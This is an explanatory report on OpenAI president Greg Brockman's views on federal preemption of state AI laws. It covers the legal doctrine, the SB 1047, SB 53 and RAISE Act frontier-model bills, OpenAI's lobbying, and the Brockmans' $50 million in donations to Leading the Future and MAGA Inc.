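# Greg Brockman on federal preemption and state AI regulation

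## What federal preemption means, and what Brockman proposed in 2023

Greg Brockman is a co-founder and the president of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In 2023 he co-signed a proposal for an international body to oversee the most powerful AI systems, and in 2025 he and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for one national AI law in place of state laws. His view matters because AI laws would bind the company he helps run, and because he has spent heavily to influence whether states or the federal government write them.

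### How preemption works

Federal preemption is the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, or all state law in a field that Congress reserves for itself. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two types. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer that displacement from what Congress did.

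The reach of an express preemption clause depends on its wording. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal essay on a bill from that year, compared three formulas. A clause against state laws "relating to" AI would preempt any law that has a connection to AI or even refers to it. The federal anti-spam law uses the much narrower "expressly regulates", which covers a state law only if its text names and regulates the federal subject. The 2026 bill used "specifically regulating", which falls somewhere between the two. No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so nobody can be sure how judges would read it. Bullock expects them to consider what a state law does as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, for instance, the Supreme Court threw out California's ban on selling certain pig meat because it worked in practice as a command to slaughterhouses,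 which federal law barred states from regulating.

Implied preemption takes several forms (Duke University, 2022). Congress may have regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states nothing to add, or the federal interest in the field may be dominant. A company may be unable to obey both the federal and the state rule. In obstacle preemption, a company could obey both, but the state rule would frustrate Congress's purpose.

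Whether a state rule is an obstacle often depends on whether Congress meant its own rule as a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law gives AI developers ten days to report a serious accident, and a state requires the report within three. The state rule remains in force if the federal rule is a floor, but is preempted if the federal rule is a ceiling, even though a developer could satisfy both by reporting within three days. Interference with a federal ceiling is one of the grounds for implied preemption in the Congressional Research Service primer, so a ceiling can override state law without an express preemption clause. Congress can also preserve certain state laws with a savings clause, though its effect depends heavily on the exact wording.

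Congress can preempt state AI laws with or without replacing them. It can put federal duties on the same companies, or it can pass a bare moratorium, which bans enforcement of state AI laws for a set period and adds no federal rules. Politicians defend both as "one national standard", although a bare moratorium sets no standard.

A president cannot void a state law just by signing an order. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a general guide by a legal advocacy group, quotes the Supreme Court as saying that an agency without that authority "literally has no power to act". Similarly, an executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers, such as running the executive branch. A president without either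 basis for an order can still tell federal lawyers to sue a state or staff to draft a bill. A court or Congress then decides whether the state law survives.

### Federal attempts since 2025

Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to preempt state AI laws, recently with some help from Democrats. As of December 2026, these efforts have not produced a preemption statute.

- Summer 2025: Congress considered a moratorium that would have preempted all state laws aimed at AI in particular and replaced them with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. The Senate struck it out.
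- November and December 2025: Republican lawmakers circulated preemption language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump wanted it in the annual defense bill, and Republicans dropped it from that bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial", according to the news report *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.
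- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an executive order. It directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law preempting state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. That request went to the one branch that could grant it, and the order did not itself void any state law.
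- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It paired federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
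- 23 July 2026: The same two members introduced part of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. Seven weeks of feedback had led them to narrow its preemption, Capitol Releases noted.
- December 2026: Congress has still not settled the matter. In mid-September, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills out of committee and none on the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same month. Democrats won the November midterms and will hold both chambers from January, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

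The usual case for preemption, the patchwork argument, is that differing state AI laws slow innovation without making anyone safer. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made this argument in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), warning that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would hold American companies back against China and do little for consumers.

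The extent of the patchwork depends on the subject. For frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, the patchwork argument looks weak so far. Bullock reads the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, and the June bill copies some of California's nearly verbatim. State laws vary a good deal more on other subjects. For example, Texas prohibits developing AI with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes, and Idaho has a child-safety law for chatbots.

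The June draft shows what preemption with replacement rules involves. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Developers would also have had to publish a model card with each release, report critical safety incidents and submit to independent auditors. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have licensed the auditors and written their rules. In return, the draft would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". State laws that apply generally, not just to AI, would have stayed in force.

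Bullock thought the federal half of this bargain was better than anything the states could do. Illinois also requires audits, but the AI company picks and pays its auditor, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed standards. Auditors would therefore compete for clients by causing them the least trouble. A federal regulator could set minimum requirements and revoke licences.

Even so, he judged the draft harmful on balance because its preemption reached so far. "Development" included training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model was ready for release. If courts looked at practical effects, the clause could have preempted the three state laws on frontier safety, parts of the Texas law, a Colorado law and perhaps many child-safety rules for chatbots that companies can meet only by changing how they train a model. He worried most about losing the laws that states would otherwise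 pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks grew. Some commentators read the clause much more narrowly, as replacing only the three state frontier laws with federal equivalents. Bullock would have accepted that, and asked the sponsors to write it in plainly if that was what they meant.

The FRONTIER Act moved partway toward Brockman's position. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a uniform national standard for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk", which covers far less than everything that happens to a model before release. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

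### Brockman's positions before 2023

Brockman came to AI from Stripe, an online payments company that he helped grow from four people to 250 as a founding engineer, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). His record on AI policy goes back at least to 2016, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee as OpenAI's chief technology officer. In his *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he asked for more federal money for basic research, citing evidence that the best level of funding was two to four times what the country spent. He also wanted public contests to measure what AI could do, and he wanted the government to monitor the field and forecast when important applications would arrive. Through regular meetings with officials, OpenAI and its peers would learn what to track, so that government could "calibrate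 policy responses". He did not ask for regulation or specify what those responses should be.

On 26 June 2018, Brockman took a more urgent message to two House subcommittees (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). His subject was now artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he said that the computing power behind the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. He saw rapid change as the core danger of AGI, because society could end up somewhere bad before anyone noticed where it was heading. He also warned that a military arms race could push governments to deploy AGI before anyone had verified that it was safe.

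He made only two recommendations. He again called for measurement, and he called for laying the foundations for international coordination, since AGI's impact "won't track national boundaries". As a first step, each government would build a team to measure AI progress, which would give those teams a reason to talk to their foreign counterparts and agree on global standards. He did not propose licences or compulsory audits, and he did not mention state law in his written testimony in either year.

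In March 2019, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, published the blog post *The OpenAI Mission* on the day they announced a new corporate structure for OpenAI, which Brockman and Sutskever (2019) explained in *OpenAI LP*. *The OpenAI Mission* compared AGI to a hyper-effective company, able to do enormous good and, if nobody properly checks it, enormous damage. They argued that powerful systems are hard to change after deployment, as the difficulty of adding security to the internet had shown. They therefore thought it important to address AGI's "safety and policy risks before it is created". Brockman had already used the internet comparison before the Senate in 2016. He did not say in either place which government should act, or with what powers.

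### "Governance of superintelligence"

Brockman did discuss powers in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post he published with Sutskever and chief executive Sam Altman on the company's website on 22 May. It counts as both a company position and a view that Brockman signed by name. He made a similar case in person that month. Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023) reports a conference conversation in which he said it was time to start thinking about superintelligence.

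The three used "superintelligence" to mean future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that the world could not just react to problems as they appeared, because the risk might be existential. They named nuclear energy and synthetic biology as technologies of the same kind.

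They first proposed coordination among the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would become part of, or the developers could agree to limit how much frontier AI capability grows each year, backed by a new organisation. This is a striking proposal from the heads of an AI company, and it goes well beyond anything in the federal bills of 2026.

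That organisation was to be "something like an IAEA". The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed them, and set security requirements. Brockman and his co-authors hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this practical. In one respect the AI agency would have had more power than the IAEA, because it could have limited the release of a company's product. The IAEA does not license reactors or decide which of them may run, which is a job for national regulators.

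Under the proposal, companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then put those requirements into practice. The proposal gave no dates for these steps and did not say how governments would agree to the agency. It also said that someone had to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which it called an open research question.

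Much of the post is about what the agency should not regulate. Brockman and his co-authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without this kind of regulation, including burdens such as licences and audits. They put the systems of 2023 below that threshold and felt that the risks were comparable to those of other internet technologies. They feared that strict rules for such systems would weaken the focus on the really dangerous ones. They also wanted the agency to stick to existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to individual countries.

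The proposal's weak spot is the threshold that decides which systems need strict oversight, because it gives no number or test for it. A developer that wanted little regulation could endorse the whole proposal and keep maintaining that its models had not yet reached the threshold. Someone who thought that the models of 2026 had crossed it could cite the same paragraphs in favour of compulsory audits and limits on release. For systems above the threshold, the three wanted an outside authority with the power to restrict deployment. The proposal therefore does not support light-touch regulation of those systems, meaning rules that rely on disclosure and voluntary testing, with no approval needed before release.

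They also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that. They did not propose stopping the work. They argued that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail.

The post does not mention US states, state law or preemption. The only governments it discusses are countries and an international authority above them. A supporter of preemption can point out that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever went from companies straight to countries and gave the states no role. A supporter of state laws can answer that the three asked for binding oversight of the most powerful systems, that Congress has not supplied it, and that they did not say states should wait. A treaty would have raised the question of preemption, because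 the Supremacy Clause covers treaties as well as statutes, and Congress would have had to decide whether the international rules were a floor or a ceiling for the states. A moratorium like the one in 2025 is harder to reconcile with the post, because it would remove state rules without creating the national ones that the three men described as a step towards the international agency.

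## Three state bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Brockman's 2023 proposal gave the states no role, but Congress passed nothing, so states wrote the country's rules for frontier models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, and New York's passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. SB 1047 would have stopped companies from releasing some models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which became law, mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report accidents.

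### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed it in late August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year.

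Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol under SB 1047. The protocol would have had to include tests for "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

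If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Of the three bills, SB 1047 came closest to what Brockman, Altman and Sutskever had proposed in 2023 for the most powerful systems. It included compulsory audits, security requirements, a limit on release and a threshold based on computing power. But the developer would have judged the risk first, and the state could have sued if it disagreed, whereas the international agency in the 2023 proposal could have inspected a system and restricted it directly.

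Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), left out the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the audits. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the cost test. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

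A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. It must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

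Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Legislators had weakened the bill. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and narrowed the definition of some incidents to those that result in harm. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) therefore counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, which is a serious gap in a law meant to give officials early warning.

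SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from enforcing rules they adopted in 2025 or later on catastrophic risk from frontier developers. California thus preempted local rules within the state, much as supporters of federal preemption want to preempt state rules nationwide. The law also lets state officials accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter.

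### The RAISE Act, before and after Hochul's changes

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

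Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law much closer to California's. She opened negotiations with a near-copy of SB 53, and legislators won back some stronger terms, according to City & State (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025 on the basis of an agreement to amend it, according to her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate (2026) published the replacement text in January. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

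| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as it became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some models fine-tuned from them | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus some smaller models derived from them | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Any that trains a covered model | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
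| Ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

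Cooley also says the amendments removed an audit requirement and a section on whistleblowers, but the bill that passed in June had neither.

The final law kept the 72-hour deadline, but the amendments reduced what developers have to report. The June version required a developer to report stolen weights or a critical failure of its controls if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The final law uses California's narrower definition of a reportable incident.

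In other respects New York went further than California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on large developers, will administer the law. Those developers must register with the office at least every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The office can also add reporting requirements, so the two states' rules could diverge without another vote in either legislature.

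### What OpenAI asked for in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 a week before it passed. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that rules for frontier models should "be shaped and implemented at the federal level" (OpenAI, 2024). He wrote that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that states would compete with them for scarce specialists. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He would have left states to deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and to help build data centers and power plants.

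Kwon presented federal action as already under way, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills the company supported. He said the bills would back a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research computing and train workers. None of these measures would have obliged OpenAI to do what SB 1047 required.

Some former employees publicly disagreed with the company. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), sent to Newsom and legislative leaders the next day, they warned that the race to build AGI could produce systems capable of unprecedented cyberattacks or helping make biological weapons.

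On 13 March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, as part of its proposals to the White House for a national AI action plan (Lehane, 2025). It wanted "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, and in exchange companies would voluntarily share data with the federal government. The lawyer Oliver Roberts quoted the request approvingly in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). Fortune (2025) contrasted it with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. The request for relief in return for voluntary cooperation went further than the 2024 letter, which had asked for federal regulation to replace state regulation, and was closer to the bare moratorium that Congress considered that summer.

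OpenAI took a softer line with Newsom on 12 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In a post about its letter to him, OpenAI (2025) asked California to harmonize its rules with national and international ones, but did not name the bill. It wanted the state to treat developers as compliant if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already signed the European code, so it would have qualified.

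California did not accept that proposal. SB 53 lets a federal rule replace state incident reporting, but a large developer must still publish a framework and follow it, even if it has signed other agreements. New York copied this arrangement in the RAISE Act, which OpenAI later endorsed.

### The patchwork argument at its strongest

OpenAI's August 2025 post made the patchwork argument only briefly. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that funded Leading the Future alongside the Brockmans, made it more fully in *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation between two of the firm's policy staff and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law.

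Their argument depends on a distinction between using AI and building it. A state can decide how its doctors or schools use a model, and the effects will mostly stay within the state. But developers generally sell the same model everywhere, so a state that regulates training changes the product for the whole country. Frazier compared this with cars, arguing that California may set its own speed limits but that letting it redesign the engine would cause chaos. People in Montana would have to live with decisions by California legislators they cannot vote out. In his view, the framers gave Congress power over interstate commerce to prevent this kind of problem, after rival state trade policies had threatened to break up the young country.

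Roberts also warned about the cost of compliance, since AI companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards, reporting requirements and agencies. Big companies can afford the lawyers, but startups often cannot, so laws meant to restrain the largest developers could protect them from competition. Chinese developers would avoid much of this burden. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* applied the argument to the RAISE Act, saying the act would make New York "a de facto national regulator for AI development".

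The argument about who should decide is stronger than the argument about the number of bills. Frazier counted roughly 1,100 state AI bills in 2025, but he thought the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local concerns that states should handle. The two arguments also conflict. If the strictest state effectively sets the rule for everyone, companies have one main rule to follow. The complaint that the wrong legislature wrote it is a serious objection about democratic authority, but it has little to do with the cost of complying with 50 different laws.

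### The replies

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This was largely fair. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the proposed state board, but he objected to a state overseeing them. He did not argue, for example, that the shutdown requirement was unworkable or that the audits would fail. But Wiener's reply did not rebut OpenAI's main claim that only Congress should regulate frontier models, because that claim does not depend on the details of a state bill.

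His better answer to that claim was that California had often stepped in "to fill the void left by Congressional inaction", as he told Fortune (2024), citing data privacy and social media. He doubted that Congress would pass any substantive AI law soon, and so far he has been right. Congress has yet to pass one, and CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) still expected none that year. Even Roberts, who favored preemption, acknowledged that the country had no comprehensive federal rules on AI. So for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, voluntary commitments have been the practical alternative to state law since 2024.

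Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, answered that a state gains no extra authority when Congress fails to act. That is true, but states do not need extra authority to protect their own residents. His colleague Jai Ramaswamy agreed in the same conversation that states have broad powers to regulate conduct within their borders. The disagreement is over whether a law like SB 53 protects Californians or governs the nation, and the law does some of both.

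The cost to startups is a weak objection to these particular bills. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act covered models that cost over $100 million to train. They covered new models derived from those only if the further training cost over $10 million under SB 1047 or $5 million under the RAISE Act. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under both laws, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish a basic report with each model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and report critical incidents.

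The two state laws are also very similar, as Bullock noted of their transparency rules. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found that New York copied much of California's text, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. They concluded that developers were not yet facing the large extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. Legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced similar transparency bills. The remaining differences mostly add requirements that don't conflict. For example, a company that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The federal FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) borrows from the same definitions but is stricter in one respect, because it counts stolen weights as a critical incident whether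 or not anyone gets hurt.

However, opponents of stricter state laws can claim some credit for this similarity. The RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 differed from SB 53 in whom it covered, what it banned and how heavily it punished violations. Phillips-Robins and Singer think Hochul probably moved toward California's text because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Leading the Future supported the final law, according to CNBC, but later spent against Bores over the stronger version. A patchwork of state laws was therefore a real possibility in mid-2025, at least for frontier models. New York removed most of the conflict by weakening its bill, without action by Congress.

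### What Brockman said about the bills

Brockman appears to have made no public statement about SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. He was on leave when OpenAI opposed SB 1047. His leave had begun by 6 August 2024 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent*, 2024) and ended that November (Bloomberg, 2024), so he was away for both Kwon's letter and Newsom's veto.

Brockman had been back from leave for about seven months when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, so his leave does not explain his silence on it. He also did not sign OpenAI's other two interventions. Lehane sent the March 2025 proposals, and the August 2025 post is credited only to the company. As president, Brockman may have approved of all three, but there is no public evidence from the time of what he thought of them.

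## Brockman's 2025 donations and the campaign for one national AI law

Brockman appears to have said nothing in public about the state bills, but he helped fund the campaign for one national AI law. On 12 September 2025, while the RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision, he and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that wanted a single national framework for AI. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The couple made identical gifts to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump, bringing their total to $50 million.

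### How much of the money was theirs

Leading the Future's first filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers 15 August to 31 December 2025. The super PAC took in $50.3 million in that time, nearly all of it from the Brockmans and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Brockmans gave almost exactly half. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, which the filing attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

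The Brockmans' share fell in 2026 because Andreessen Horowitz gave again and they did not. The firm and its founders gave all of the $25 million that the super PAC raised in the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PAC's receipts had reached $75.8 million by the end of June, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026).

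| Recipient and period | Total receipts | From the Brockmans | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, 15 August to 31 December 2025 | $50.3 million | $25 million | 49.7% |
| Leading the Future, 15 August 2025 to 30 June 2026 | $75.8 million | $25 million | 33.0% |
| MAGA Inc., July to December 2025 | $102 million | $25 million | 24.5% |

Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credits Greg Brockman with the whole $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., but FEC records attribute half to him and half to his wife, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. The next largest donors were the operator of the Crypto.com exchange, which gave $20 million, and the investor Konstantin Sokolov, who gave $11 million (The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates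 $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*).

News reports use the figure of $50 million for two different things. The Brockmans paid that amount to the two groups together, and they also pledged $50 million to Leading the Future alone. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported that pledge alongside an equal one from Andreessen and Horowitz. The Information wrote that the Brockmans were giving Leading the Future $50 million, but the filings show $25 million.

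The Brennan Center found that the Brockmans had no history of political giving anywhere near this scale. By comparison, Altman's largest political contribution in 2025 was $7,000, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had not given to any super PAC, and it describes the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal.

Leading the Future told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but the super PAC's own filings show $50.3 million. The FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026) lists two affiliated super PACs that took in another $10.75 million, about $10 million of which was a transfer from Leading the Future. About $74 million of the claimed total does not appear in these public accounts. Donors may have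 given it to the network's nonprofit arm, which does not have to name them, or the group may have counted pledges as money raised. The Brockmans' $25 million is a fifth of the claimed total, but their actual share of the network's funding can't be calculated from public records.

### What Leading the Future wanted

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised support. In its launch statement, the group said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States in AI or make AI's benefits harder to spread, as well as politicians who backed such policies. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, complained of "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead...*). They planned to start in New York and California,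 which both had frontier AI bills pending, and in Illinois and Ohio.

Other early backers included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. Quiroz-Gutierrez also noted that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected that summer. Brockman himself is not on record as backing it.

The campaign followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which Vlasto also worked for. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics, including $10 million against Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary. Congress later passed a stablecoin law that the industry wanted, which persuaded AI investors that the method worked.

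Leading the Future also copied the structure. It passes money to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and to American Mission, which spends on Republicans. According to *Leading the Future*, an online tracker from Citation Needed, this lets the network support candidates in both parties while obscuring where the money came from. A voter who looks up who paid for a Think Big advertisement will mostly find the name of another committee.

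The group denies that it opposes all regulation. Vlasto told CNBC in July 2026 that it wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI". He also denied that it was against state laws, citing its support for the final version of the RAISE Act. The group did support that version, after Hochul had cut the bill back to something close to California's law. This shows that it can accept a state law that relies mainly on disclosure. It has not said how strict a national law should be, or whether Congress should block state laws before passing a national one.

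### Build American AI's $10 million campaign

The network's most direct effort on preemption was a $10 million campaign that its advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, began in late November 2025. The campaign promoted what the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, called "a uniform national approach to AI". Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* reported that the nonprofit planned television, digital and social media advertising, and that such a law would probably override some of the stricter state rules. At the time, Republicans were trying to add preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump had just posted that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

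The filing does not show that Brockman paid for this campaign. The super PAC had spent $11 million by the end of 2025. Of this, $10 million went to candidates or other political committees, a category that excludes advocacy nonprofits, which leaves about $1 million for everything else, including the super PAC's own running costs. Most of the $10 million for the campaign must therefore have come from another source, or from the super PAC in 2026. The Brockmans could have given to the nonprofit directly, but it does not disclose its donors, and there is no public evidence that they did.

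Build American AI does not oppose every state law either. On 28 May 2026, it supported an Illinois AI bill but criticized its requirement for outside audits of frontier models. It thought audits would be important "if implemented properly and professionally", but worried that bureaucracies without enough expertise would make them political or useless. That complaint fits Illinois poorly because, as Bullock pointed out, companies there choose their own auditors.

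The objection is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 proposal Brockman signed for a public authority that could require audits of the most powerful systems. Someone who trusts an expert international agency more than a state government could hold both positions. But anyone who infers Brockman's views from his donation has to account for the difference.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, as its first target. Bores was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, and faced a Democratic primary in June 2026. The group spent money opposing him largely because he had pushed for a stronger RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed, according to CNBC.

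Reports of the sum range from $6 million to $8.2 million. The best figure is $8.16 million, from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker that uses FEC data and was current to 1 December. Fearn and CNBC give nearly the same number. The $6 million figure comes from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, which used filings up to June 2026 and may have missed some of the last spending before the vote.

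All of this money went through Think Big, which got $24.5 million of its $25 million from Leading the Future. The Brockmans had supplied a third of Leading the Future's receipts by the end of June. Because donations were pooled, their share of the campaign against Bores can only be roughly estimated. If each donor covered every expense in proportion to their donations, the Brockmans' share was about $2.6 million.

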